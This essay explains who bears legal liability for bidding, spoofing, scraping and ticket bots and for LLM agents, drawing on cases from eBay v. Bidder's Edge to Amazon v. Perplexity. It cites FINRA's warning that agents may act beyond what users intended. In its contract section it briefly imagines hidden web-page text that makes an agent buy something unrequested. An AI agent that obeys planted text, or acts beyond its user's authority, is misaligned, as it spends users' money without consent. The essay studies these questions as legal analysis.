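# What earlier disputes over bidding, trading, scraping and ticket bots teach about who answers for AI agents

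## The bots, the parties and the legal terms

A bot is a program that acts on a website or a market by following fixed rules that its programmer wrote. Since the late 1990s people have used bots to bid in online auctions, copy web pages, trade futures and buy concert tickets, and others have gone to court or to a regulator to stop them. A bot cannot pay damages or go to prison, so in each dispute someone has to decide which person or company answers for what it did.

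The question now comes up again for LLM agents, systems in which a large language model (the technology behind ChatGPT) chooses and carries out steps toward a goal stated in ordinary language. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents when it ruled in August 2026 in Amazon v. Perplexity, a suit over an AI shopping assistant. Stockopedia reported that Judge John Hinderaker had asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Most of the existing law concerns older programs, and it is hard to follow without knowing what they did.

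### Four kinds of bot

Sniping means placing an auction bid in the last seconds so that rivals cannot respond. According to EconPort's *Bids via a Software Bidding Agent*, a university teaching page, eBay auctions end at a fixed time, whereas a traditional auctioneer keeps the sale open until nobody will bid higher. eBay also lets bidders enter the most they would pay and raises their bids for them as needed. A sniping bot instead takes an item and a maximum price from the user, then waits to bid until a rival who would have paid more has no time left to do so. WisBlawg (2007), a University of Wisconsin law blog, described a free service that bid in the last ten seconds, and noted that sniping broke no auction rules, though some people frowned on it.

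A spoofing algorithm places orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone fills them. Willkie's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* (2017) summarizes the best-known case, in which the commodities trader Michael Coscia used a program that put a small order on one side of the market and larger orders on the other. If a trader wants to buy a few contracts cheaply, the program enters a small bid slightly below the current price, then large offers to sell. Other traders see what looks like heavy supply and lower their prices, one of them fills the small bid, and the program cancels the large offers. The program can then reverse the routine to sell the contracts at a higher price.

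Scraping means using a program to copy data from web pages. In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.*, the federal judge Ronald Whyte (2000) described a "software robot" as a program that searches, copies and retrieves from other people's websites, and that can carry out thousands of instructions a minute. Bidder's Edge was a company of 22 people whose website let shoppers search many auction sites at once. Its robot visited eBay about 100,000 times a day and copied the listings into the company's own database, which by March 2000 held more than five million items from over a hundred auction sites. A website can post a file, robots.txt, that lists what robots should not access, but the file does not block them, so compliance is up to the programmer.

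A ticket bot buys seats faster and in greater numbers than a person could. When a sale opens, it loads the seller's page in many sessions at once, picks seats, fills in names and card details, and pays. Sellers commonly cap the number of seats per customer and use tests to tell humans from programs. An operator who wants hundreds of seats to resell therefore gives the bot many accounts, payment cards and internet addresses, so that one buyer looks like many. Getting past a technical control in this way is circumvention, and the US BOTS Act has banned it in ticket sales since 2016.

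### Who stands behind the program

Four parties recur in these cases. The operator runs the bot, the toolmaker builds or supplies it, the user is the person whose request or account it acts on, and the platform is the website, exchange or ticket seller on which it acts. One person or company can fill more than one of these roles. In the spoofing case, the toolmaker was Jeremiah Park, a programmer who designed two programs on commission, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017). Coscia ordered the programs, ran them and traded with them, so he was both operator and user. eSnipe, which has placed last-second eBay bids since 2000, is both toolmaker and operator, while the bidder is the user and only fills in the details.

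| Program | Toolmaker | Operator | User | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSnipe's sniping service | eSnipe | eSnipe | the bidder | eBay |
| Coscia's spoofing programs | Jeremiah Park | Coscia | Coscia | futures exchanges |
| Bidder's Edge's scraper | Bidder's Edge | Bidder's Edge | no one, for most visits | eBay |
| Robinhood's own trading agent | Robinhood, with another company's model | open to argument | the customer | Robinhood |

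The "no one" in the third row was part of the dispute between eBay and Bidder's Edge. eBay wanted the robot to search its site only when a Bidder's Edge visitor asked for something. Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl the whole site on its own schedule, because that made its searches faster and let it alert people when an auction changed. In a June 1997 email that Whyte quoted, written before the Bidder's Edge website existed, someone at the company had already worried that a business repeatedly checking a site and distributing the results for profit was legally very different from customers using a tool to check it.

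The brokerage Robinhood, in the last row, shows how quickly roles can shift. In May 2026 it let customers connect other companies' agents to their accounts, making it the platform. In September it announced its own agent inside its app, so it also became a toolmaker, although the customer picks the OpenAI or Anthropic model that makes the choices. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that it was unclear who would be liable if agent trading went wrong. Robinhood says that hosting an agent is not financial advice, and that acting on the agent's suggestions is like asking the internet or a friend.

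Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* more bluntly tells customers who bring their own agents that they are "ultimately responsible" for the trades. If a court enforces it, a term like that can settle whether Robinhood or its customer bears a loss. It cannot bind a regulator, or a stranger on the other side of the market, because neither agreed to it.

### Degrees of fault and kinds of case

Knowing who ran a program is often only half of a case. Many rules also require a particular state of mind, and lawyers rank these roughly from most to least blameworthy. Take a ticket seller that allows four seats per buyer, and a program that buys forty:

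- The operator acted with intent if getting past the limit was the aim.
- An operator who only wanted seats quickly, but was practically certain that the program would run over the limit, acted with knowledge.
- Recklessness means that the operator saw a serious risk of this and ran the program anyway.
- Negligence needs no awareness at all. A reasonably careful operator would have tested the program or set a cap, and this one did neither.
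- Under strict liability the operator's state of mind and care are irrelevant. The program bought forty seats, and the operator answers for it.

Which of these states of mind the law requires can decide the outcome. Spoofing requires intent, the most demanding of them. The statutory definition quoted in Justia's *United States v. Coscia* (2017) is bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution." A trader whose badly tested program cancels orders by accident may be negligent but has not spoofed. A company, like a program, has no mind of its own, so courts generally look for intent or knowledge in the people who acted for it.

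Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. If the operator of the ticket program broke the law, the toolmaker who sold it might also be liable for urging customers to beat the limit, for knowingly helping them do it, or for profiting from it while able to stop it. The details vary by field of law, but usually someone must have committed the underlying wrong before anyone else can be secondarily liable.

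Who brings the case also matters. In a private suit, the injured party, such as eBay, asks for money or for an order to stop, and under US law it generally has to show that its version is more likely true than not. In a regulator's action, a public agency seeks penalties, a trading ban or the return of profits. A prosecution can end in prison, and the government must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The same conduct can lead to more than one kind of case. Coscia settled with the US futures regulator (the CFTC) and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority before US prosecutors tried him, and Cleary Gottlieb notes that the trial testimony largely matched those settlements. He was convicted and sentenced to 36 months in prison. Some statutes, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US anti-hacking law, allow both private suits and prosecutions. When a judge interprets a phrase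 in the CFAA in a dispute between two companies, that interpretation can also affect who has committed a crime.

Private suits are slow, so a plaintiff will often ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops the conduct before trial. The judge then has to predict how the case will come out. Under the test that Whyte applied in 2000, eBay could get an injunction by showing that it would probably win at trial and might suffer harm that money could not repair. It could also get one by raising serious questions about the merits and showing that denying the injunction would hurt it much more than granting it would hurt Bidder's Edge. The Supreme Court tightened the test in 2008, and a plaintiff now has to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Some of the main rulings on bots and agents, including the one in Amazon v. Perplexity, come from this early stage and rest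 on less evidence than a judgment after trial.

### How LLM agents differ from bots

LLM agents already act on live websites and markets, though most of their work is elsewhere. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. These tools are functions that an agent can call, for example to click in a browser or send a payment. Over those 16 months, tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of estimated use. Stein based the estimates on downloads, which do not show whether an agent called the tool, and 90% of downloads were for software and IT work. In its summary of the research, also titled *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute counted 46 packages of tools that could make payments in January 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later.

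*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a paper by Staufer, Feng and colleagues presented in June 2026, documented 30 prominent agents and found that developers promoted seven of them for jobs like filling in forms, ordering and booking. Robinhood (2026) reported in September that over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents to trade in, and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Those tools look up balances and prices as well as place orders, so the number of trades is presumably far lower.

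Nobody writes an LLM agent's steps in advance. To qualify for Staufer and colleagues' index, an agent had to be able to pursue a broad objective (their example is "make money") without step-by-step instructions. Coscia's program, by contrast, contained the routine for cancelling the large orders before it made its first trade, and its designer could testify that Coscia had wanted something "[l]ike a decoy." With an agent, there is only the instruction and sometimes a record of what the model did next. Staufer and colleagues found detailed traces of actions in 10 of their 30 agents.

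How much an agent decides depends on the instruction. One of Robinhood's sample instructions tells the agent to buy $100 of a stock whenever it falls 2% in a day, which is an old-fashioned trading rule in plain English. Another asks for a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, which leaves nearly every choice to the model. FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, has warned that agents may act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.

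The toolmaker also tends to stay involved for the whole task. A programmer could hand over a finished trading program and never see it again. An LLM agent usually needs its model at every step, and the model usually runs on a company's servers. According to the Ninth Circuit, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity and gets back instructions on how to navigate. OpenAI is even more involved in ChatGPT Agent, because it also hosts the virtual computer that runs the browser. Often another company is involved too, because most of the agents in the index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, regardless of who built the product.

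There are exceptions on both sides. People can run openly published models on their own machines, and some of the old bots ran on the toolmaker's servers. AuctionStealer, a sniping service, advertises that it places every bid from its own servers. But its users have already set the item and the price, so the server handles little beyond the timing, whereas an agent's server works out what to do next.

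Finally, a ticket bot is made to buy tickets, while an LLM agent is a general product. When Robinhood (2026) began accepting agents in May, it suggested that customers have them rebalance a portfolio, buy a coveted pair of sneakers once the price drops below $300, find the cheapest flight, or book a table at the most exclusive restaurant in town as soon as one comes free. The last of these is close to a ticket bot's job. Robinhood had not built these agents. Its setup page covers Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, among others, and the connection accepts any other assistant that supports the same open standard. Someone who sells a ticket bot knows what customers want it for. The maker of a general assistant knows that some customers will use it to trade shares and some to chase scarce goods, but may not know which ones until the request arrives.

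## Bidding bots: when a program's bid binds the person behind it

The user of a sniping bot picks the item and the top price, so the main legal question is whether the bot's bid commits the user to pay. eBay tells users in *How bidding works* that a bid is a binding contract.

### Why a last-second bid can pay

eBay's software raises a bid only as far as it needs to, in steps that depend on the price. According to eBay's *Automatic bidding*, the step on its Canadian site is $1 for prices from $25 to $99.99. The winner therefore usually pays about one step more than the runner-up's limit, however high the winner's own limit was.

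Suppose Anna and Ben want the same used camera on eBay. Anna would pay up to $90, but she starts with a limit of $40 and plans to raise it if somebody outbids her. Ben would pay up to $120. If Ben enters $120 on the first day, the price goes to $41 and eBay tells Anna she has been outbid. She tries $50, then $60, and each time the software bids a dollar more for Ben. She gives up at $90 and Ben pays $91. If Ben instead enters his $120 with five seconds left, the price again goes to $41, but the auction closes before Anna can respond.

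| | Anna starts at $40 and raises her limit when outbid | Anna enters $90 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ben bids on the first day | Ben pays $91 | Ben pays $91 |
| Ben bids in the last seconds | Ben pays $41 | Ben pays $91 |

So sniping works against people who bid in small steps, but not against someone who enters their true limit at the start. It is also risky, because late bids sometimes fail to arrive. *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (Roth and Ockenfels, 2002) reports that 4.5% of eSnipe's late bids failed in September 2000. At that rate, sniping against the first Anna is worth about $75 to Ben on average (95.5% of the $79 between his limit and the price), compared with $29 for bidding early. Against the second Anna, it is worth just under $28, slightly less than bidding early.

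To test whether people snipe for this reason or just put off bidding, Roth and Ockenfels compared eBay with Amazon, which then ran similar auctions but kept each one open until ten minutes had passed without a bid. Anna would always have had time to reply there. They studied 240 auctions from each site, completed between October 1999 and January 2000. On eBay, 89 had a bid in the last minute and 29 had one in the last ten seconds. On Amazon, only one bid arrived in the last minute. More experienced bidders bid later on eBay but somewhat earlier on Amazon, a difference that procrastination doesn't easily explain.

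The two sites may have attracted different people. To rule out this explanation, *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions* (Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth, 2005) used controlled experiments and found that the difference in ending rules alone was enough to produce the gap.

Bidders have other reasons to wait. A dealer who bids early on an antique shows other bidders that it is worth having, and Roth and Ockenfels found more late bidding on eBay's antiques than on its computers. A late bid also gives a dishonest seller less time to push up the price with fake bids. The economists sent questionnaires to 368 late bidders. A fifth replied, and 91% of those said they usually planned to bid late. But over 90% never used sniping software and instead bid by hand, some with clocks set to eBay's time. Banning the software would have left most of this sniping in place, whereas Amazon's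 ending rule removed most of the reason for it.

### How eBay and the German courts treated sniping software

eBay kept its fixed closing times. On a 1999 page that Roth and Ockenfels quote, it recommended bidding one's maximum early and explained that it would not accept complaints about sniping. In Germany it took a harder line and banned sniping services in 2002. Two regional courts then came to opposite conclusions about whether the software was unfair competition.

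In 2002 the Hamburg court held that it was. A sniping service needs the user's eBay password, and the auction terms required users to keep it secret. The court also thought the software kept prices down and that bidders without it had no chance against those who had it.

In 2003 the Berlin court disagreed. The court considered the danger of unfairness abstract because few bidders used the software. It reasoned that a sniper still had to beat the highest bid, which was good for the seller, and that it was unclear whether sniping reduced sellers' overall earnings. It added that a platform could ban the software by contract. The legal scholars Leible and Sosnitza went further that year, arguing that such a ban would be invalid because it would unreasonably disadvantage users.

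The economics partly supports both courts. In the camera auction, sniping costs the seller $50, the kind of loss the Hamburg court feared. But experts may prefer auctions where they can hide their interest until the end, and Roth and Ockenfels declined to say which ending rule sellers should choose. Both points fit the Berlin court's caution better.

The dispute faded without a ruling from a higher court. According to the German consumer guide *Vor Auktionsende blitzschnell zuschlagen*, the courts issued only interim orders against distributing the programs, lifted some of them, and never condemned the programs' use. The guide adds that eBay removed the ban from its German terms after 12 March 2014. A reader commented in 2018 that sniping software was forbidden, but in October 2019 another reader quoted an eBay help page that allowed it.

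eBay has been less relaxed about LLM agents. Its user agreement already banned robots, scrapers and "other automated means" of access without permission, the sort of activity it had sued Bidder's Edge over. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* compared the old clause with a new version that specifically covers buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review." The change was due to take effect on 20 February 2026, as PYMNTS reported in *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents*.

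eBay had already put similar language in its robots.txt file. CX Network dates that change to December 2025 and notes that the instructions for eBay's shopping-cart pages made an exception for Google's shopping bot. The file also blocks bots from named companies, including Perplexity, according to EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision*. In the view of EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents*, the ban presumably leaves out ChatGPT, because eBay had worked with OpenAI to try out its Operator agent. The ban therefore turns on permission, and eBay can let in the agents it likes.

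Read literally, "other automated means" would also cover eSnipe. A sniping service can better argue that its bids had human review, because a person chose the item and the price, even if nobody was watching when the bid went in. That argument can't be made for an agent told to find and buy a good used camera.

Breaking eBay's terms doesn't necessarily undo the purchase. The user agreement is a contract between eBay and the user, and eBay can enforce it by suspending the account or going to court. The sale is a separate contract between the buyer and the seller. If a buyer used a forbidden agent, eBay may close the account and the seller may still demand payment.

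### Contracts that no person reviews

Contract law generally goes by what a person's words and actions would reasonably mean to the other side, much more than by the person's private thoughts. In 2001, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this to an online auction. A car dealer had listed a Volkswagen Passat on ricardo.de with a starting price of 10 marks and no minimum selling price. The catalogue price was 57,000 marks. The highest bid, 26,350 marks, arrived eight seconds before the end, and the dealer refused to deliver the car.

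The regional court in Münster sided with the dealer, reasoning that nobody could assume he would agree to sell at such a loss. A higher court reversed that decision, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the reversal. By starting the auction, the dealer had accepted the highest bid in advance, whatever the amount. He could have protected himself by setting a minimum price. The sale was valid although nobody at the dealership had approved the final price.

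Statutes in the United States have much the same effect. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without human review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms. A program and a person can also form one.

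The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is worded more defensively. It bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." E-SIGN leaves other law to determine when an action is attributable. Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters understood a person's acts to include those of the person's electronic agent.

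In cases about stolen passwords, German courts have ruled that an account holder does not have to pay for a thief's bid, and that use of the password alone doesn't prove who placed the bid. Someone who gives their password to a sniping service is in a different position, because the service bids on their instructions.

UETA's official comment describes an electronic agent as a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The act treats such an agent as able to act only within its preset programming. But the comment allows for programs that might one day act autonomously, and leaves it to courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happens.

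Section 10 of UETA makes an exception to the rule for some human errors. A person who makes an error while dealing with another party's program can avoid its effect if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must promptly notify the other side, take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, and not have benefited from it. For example, a customer who means to order two lamps types 22, and the shop's program charges the card at once. If the program had first displayed the order and asked for confirmation, the customer would not have this protection. Most other errors are governed by the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

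### Quoine v. B2C2

The best-known case applying that law to two trading programs comes from Singapore. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it, using a program called Quoter that took prices from other exchanges and posted orders based on them. B2C2, a trading firm, used its own program, and no person approved its orders. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update Quoter to match. Without outside prices, Quoter stopped posting orders to exchange ether for bitcoin, leaving fewer open orders on the exchange.

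B2C2's program calculated its prices from that list. Maxime Boonen, the co-founder who designed the program, had set it to offer ether at a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin each when it had too little data. The market rate was about 0.04. Meanwhile, because the market was thin, Quoine's software calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed funds no longer had enough collateral. It automatically closed their positions by buying ether at the best price available, which was B2C2's. In a few seconds on 19 April, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, compared with about 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

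Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms made completed trades irreversible. B2C2 sued. Quoine mainly argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had bought under a mistake about the price. In Singapore a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known and acted unconscionably.

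Only programs were involved in the trades, so nobody at B2C2 knew about them as they happened. Simon Thorley, the trial judge, found that the programs were deterministic, meaning they always produced the same output from the same input, and that they had no mind of their own. He therefore looked at what Boonen knew when writing the relevant part of the program.

In February 2020 four of the five judges in the Court of Appeal accepted this approach and counted anything the programmer learned up to the time of the contract. They asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the 10-bitcoin price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that mistake, and concluded that he had not. They also thought the customers had made the wrong sort of mistake, because their assumption that the exchange would block trades so far from the market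 price was about how the platform worked and not about a term of the contract.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let the reversal stand. In his view, courts should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Trading by program is appealing because nobody has to watch, but if only the programmer's earlier knowledge counts, a firm can keep the profit from an obvious error because nobody was there to notice it.

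Quoine won a separate point about trust law but still had to compensate B2C2 for breaking the contract. That outcome is defensible even if Mance had the better view of mistake. Quoine had caused the fault, its software had forced the purchases, and it had written the term that made trades final. A platform that wants to cancel absurd trades can reserve the right in its rules.

Thorley kept his decision narrow and expected the law on a program's knowledge to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own. His test requires a programmer who chose the price, or at least the formula for it, and an LLM agent may have no such person behind it. The model's developers know nothing about the particular sale, and the user may know only the instruction they gave. Mance's test is easier to apply to an agent because it depends on how the deal looks to a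 reasonable person and doesn't require anyone to have programmed the price.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Businesses also answer for what their programs tell customers. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, flew, and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

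Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission." He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. He saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

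Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract for a cheaper fare. The distinction could matter to a company whose chatbot gave a wrong answer despite careful testing, since a company that took reasonable care is not negligent but could usually still be held to a binding promise. The decision does not bind other courts, and the airline had provided no information about how the chatbot worked. Still, it is hard to see why the result should change if the chatbot used a large language model.

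### When an LLM agent misreads its instruction

Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to buy two of a particular chair "if they're under $200." The user means $200 for the pair. The agent takes $200 as the limit for each chair, finds them at $190 each, and orders two from a shop's website for $380.

Under section 14 of UETA, the agent and the shop's software can form a contract without anyone reviewing it. The user is most likely bound by the order. They chose the agent and set it to work, so the order is probably attributable to them, and an order for two chairs at the advertised price looks normal to the shop.

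The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense. On that view, the $200 limit is a private setting on the user's own tool, and the shop has no reason to know about it, so arguing that the AI agent exceeded its authority may not help the user. If a human assistant had made the purchase, the user might not have to pay, unless the user had given the shop reason to think the assistant could spend that much.

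Section 10 doesn't fit well either. It protects a person who makes an error in dealing with someone else's program, but this user was dealing with their own agent, and the agent made the error by misreading. If the shop's site displayed the order before taking payment, there was also a chance to correct it, although only the agent saw the order. The result would be different if the customer had been talking to the shop's own LLM agent. If that agent turned a clear request for two chairs into an order for 22, the customer never agreed to buy 22, and the shop would have trouble blaming its software after *Moffatt*.

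That leaves the ordinary law of mistake. In the United States, one side's mistake about a basic assumption can undo a contract if it has a material effect and that side did not bear the risk of it. Enforcement must also be unconscionable, or the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. This doesn't help someone who has bought two chairs at the normal price. It might help someone whose order sent 200 chairs to a small apartment, because a shop assistant reading that order would have called to check. If only software processed the order, a court has to decide whether the shop "had reason to know" something that no person there saw. The judges in *Quoine* disagreed over a similar question, and Mance's approach would give the user a better chance.

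It is less certain that a purchase binds the user if someone else interferes with the agent. A web page might contain hidden text that causes an agent to buy something its user never asked for. As with a stolen password, someone else caused the purchase, but the user started the agent and gave it the means to pay, and the shop may be innocent. If the shop planted the text, it should not be able to enforce the sale, because it caused the mistake. If a third party planted it, contract law alone does not clearly settle whether the user is bound.

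In the simple case, the loss first falls on the user. Many shops accept returns, and in the European Union a consumer who buys online from a business can usually withdraw within 14 days, so the cost may be only the postage. Returns don't help with a share purchase that has lost value by the time the user sees it. The user can try to recover the money from the toolmaker, but may have accepted a term like Robinhood's, which makes customers responsible for their own agents' trades. A toolmaker can also have the agent stop and show the user the total before it pays. The user can then catch the $380, but if they approve it without reading, they will find it much harder to blame the agent.

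## Scraping bots: harm to servers and breach of site terms

A scraper buys nothing, so there is no sale to enforce or undo. The dispute is between a site owner who wants the copying to stop and a company that never had permission or has lost it. In the United States, site owners have mostly relied on trespass to chattels, an old tort that covers interfering with other people's belongings, and on contract, through terms of use that forbid bots.

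### What a trespass claim needs

Trespass to chattels protects movable property, but less strongly than the law protects land. Someone who walks across a field without permission is liable even if they leave no mark, while someone who leans on a parked car is liable only if they dent it or keep the owner from using it for a substantial time. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the standard summary of US law on the subject, the car's owner doesn't need a lawsuit against a harmless meddler because they can push the meddler away.

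The intent requirement is easy to meet. *When Animals Attack* (Fischer, 2001) explains that the defendant only has to intend to make contact with the property, and need not know that this violates anyone's rights. People who run scrapers plainly intend them to contact websites, so the arguments have been about permission and damage.

In 1996 a California appeals court applied the tort of trespass to chattels to electronic signals, reasoning that they were physical enough to count as contact. It let a phone company recover from the families of two minors who had used a computer to search for its long-distance codes. A year later, a federal court in Ohio applied the idea to junk email. According to *The Continuing Expansion of Cyberspace Trespass to Chattels* (Quilter, 2002), that court also counted lost customer goodwill and wasted staff time as harm, although the servers had kept working.

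### eBay v. Bidder's Edge

Whyte ruled that, to win, eBay had to show that Bidder's Edge had intentionally interfered with eBay's computer system without permission and that the interference had caused damage.

Whether Bidder's Edge had permission was the easier question. In April 1999 eBay agreed to let the company crawl its site for 90 days while they negotiated a license. The talks failed, and Bidder's Edge stopped when eBay asked it to. In November, after learning that rival sites were still listing eBay's auctions, Bidder's Edge started again. eBay blocked 169 internet addresses that it believed the robot was using. Bidder's Edge got around the blocks by rotating its requests through proxy servers, machines run by others that hid where the requests came from.

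Bidder's Edge argued that nobody can trespass on a website that is open to the public. Whyte answered that the servers were eBay's private property and that eBay could set conditions on their use. He also thought it didn't matter whether Bidder's Edge had accepted eBay's user agreement, because eBay had told the company directly to stop.

eBay had more trouble showing damage. It estimated that the robot's 100,000 daily requests made up as much as 1.53% of all the requests it received, while Bidder's Edge put the share at no more than 1.11%. eBay claimed losses of between $45,323 and $61,804 over ten months, but it had calculated them by assigning Bidder's Edge a proportional share of the cost of running the system. It hadn't identified any extra cost caused by the robot, and it couldn't link the robot to any slowdown. Bidder's Edge may have been partly to blame for the missing link, since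 it wiped several of its servers within days of the lawsuit and destroyed logs that might have shown a connection. It said the hardware had failed, and Whyte left the question for trial.

eBay compared the robot to an army of 100,000 robots entering a shop each day to check the prices. Whyte pointed out that these robots would make up fewer than two in every hundred customers, and that the other customers would never see them.

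The judge granted the preliminary injunction anyway. He counted any capacity that Bidder's Edge used, however little, as damage because eBay could not use it. He also worried that if he refused, other companies would crawl the site too, and together they might overwhelm it. He wrote that California law "does not require eBay to wait for such a disaster."

The order barred Bidder's Edge from copying the auction database with any automated program unless eBay agreed in writing. eBay had to post a $2 million bond in case the order turned out to be wrong. Bidder's Edge appealed, then settled and went out of business, as Quilter recounts, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

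### How many imitators would it take?

eBay's experts had encouraged the worry about imitators. One asked what would happen if 30 or 40 companies adopted the same business model, and another imagined a hundred users or more with crawlers of their own. A third thought that only a few more "rude robots" would bring eBay "to its knees." If every newcomer made as many requests as Bidder's Edge, they would have increased the rest of eBay's traffic by these amounts:

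| Number of crawlers | Increase, using Bidder's Edge's 1.11% | Increase, using eBay's 1.53% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 6% | 8% |
| 40 | 45% | 62% |
| 100 | 112% | 155% |

The third expert was exaggerating, because a busy site should be able to absorb another 8%. Forty crawlers would have been a real burden, but whether they would have crashed the site depends on how much spare capacity eBay had. The prediction that others would follow was reasonable, since Bidder's Edge had gone back to crawling because its rivals were doing it.

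Now suppose shoppers, rather than companies, send the bots, and one shopper's LLM agent opens 50 pages to find a used camera. The percentages in the case imply that eBay received roughly 6.5 to 9 million requests a day, so that search would have been less than a thousandth of one percent of its daily traffic. Two thousand such searches a day would equal the traffic from Bidder's Edge's robot, and a million a day would equal the traffic from 500 such robots.

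Many of those page views would replace ones people would have made themselves. If the shopper would have opened the same 50 pages by hand, the agent adds no load to eBay's servers. The load grows when people give agents instructions they would never have the patience to carry out themselves. An agent that repeats the search every ten minutes makes 7,200 requests a day, and 14 of those agents make about as many as Bidder's Edge did.

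In its negotiations with Bidder's Edge, eBay was willing to accept searches that a visitor had asked for, partly because they put less load on its system. In the 1997 email, someone at Bidder's Edge similarly distinguished customers using a tool from a business crawling for profit. An agent that searches once at its user's request resembles the customer with a tool, while a toolmaker that crawls shops in advance to build its own catalogue is doing what Bidder's Edge did. But eBay's position in the negotiations never became a legal rule. Whyte's order covered automated copying of the database whether or not a visitor had asked for it.

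It also matters whose requests a court adds together. Bidder's Edge made all 100,000 requests itself. If each shopper counts as the visitor to the site, no single visitor does measurable harm, and a judge would have to stop one person's agent because of what a million other people might do. If the toolmaker counts as the visitor, its traffic adds up quickly. The Ninth Circuit in Amazon v. Perplexity treated the user as the one who "accessed" the site under the anti-hacking laws, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Trespass is a separate claim, but a court that took the same view in a trespass case would make the imitators argument much harder to use against toolmakers.

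### The courts ask for real harm

Judges disagreed from the start. Tickets.com used a program to collect event times and places from Ticketmaster's site, then listed them with links to where the tickets were sold. In March 2000, two months before the eBay ruling, a federal judge in Los Angeles dismissed Ticketmaster's trespass claim. According to Quilter, the judge found it hard to see how entering a public website could be a trespass, "since all are invited to enter." He reconsidered the question after Whyte's decision but still refused an injunction, because Ticketmaster had shown neither physical harm to its computers nor enough obstruction of their basic function.

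A federal court in New York reached the opposite result later that year. Register.com sold internet domain names and kept a public database of their registrants. Verio, a competitor, used a robot to find new registrants and sent them sales pitches. Register.com's evidence of harm to its system was largely discredited, but the judge ruled for the company anyway, holding that "mere possessory interference" was enough. That removed most of what remained of the requirement to show damage. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the injunction in 2004, relying on the same fear that Whyte had, that other companies would send their own robots and overload the system.

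By then the California Supreme Court had taken a stricter view in *Intel v. Hamidi*, a case that didn't involve scraping. Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six emails criticizing the company's employment practices to about 35,000 of its staff, and continued after Intel told him to stop. A lower appeals court decided that Intel didn't need evidence of harm to its computers because it was asking for an injunction rather than money. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 4–3 in June 2003. The majority held that an electronic message is not a trespass if it "neither damages the recipient computer system nor impairs its functioning." According to Internet Library, a collection of internet case summaries, the emails had not slowed Intel's system at all. Intel had also complained about the economic cost of the emails, but that was not an injury to its computers.

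The *Hamidi* majority did not overrule *eBay*, a federal trial court's reading of California law that had never bound it. A summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, says the court distinguished the earlier case by quantity, because Hamidi's emails were too few to cause comparable harm. That account is generous to *eBay*, since Judge Whyte had found no slowdown either. His view that any use of a server's capacity counts as damage cannot survive *Hamidi*. His fear of imitators might still support an injunction, but eBay had only shown that irreparable harm was possible, which has not been enough since 2008. Today it would need evidence that other crawlers were likely to follow and that they would strain its servers.

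Copying does not count as damage either. In a later California decision, summarized by the law firm Severson & Werson, the defendants had copied private legal and medical files without permission. The trespass claim failed because the files were intact and their owners could still use them.

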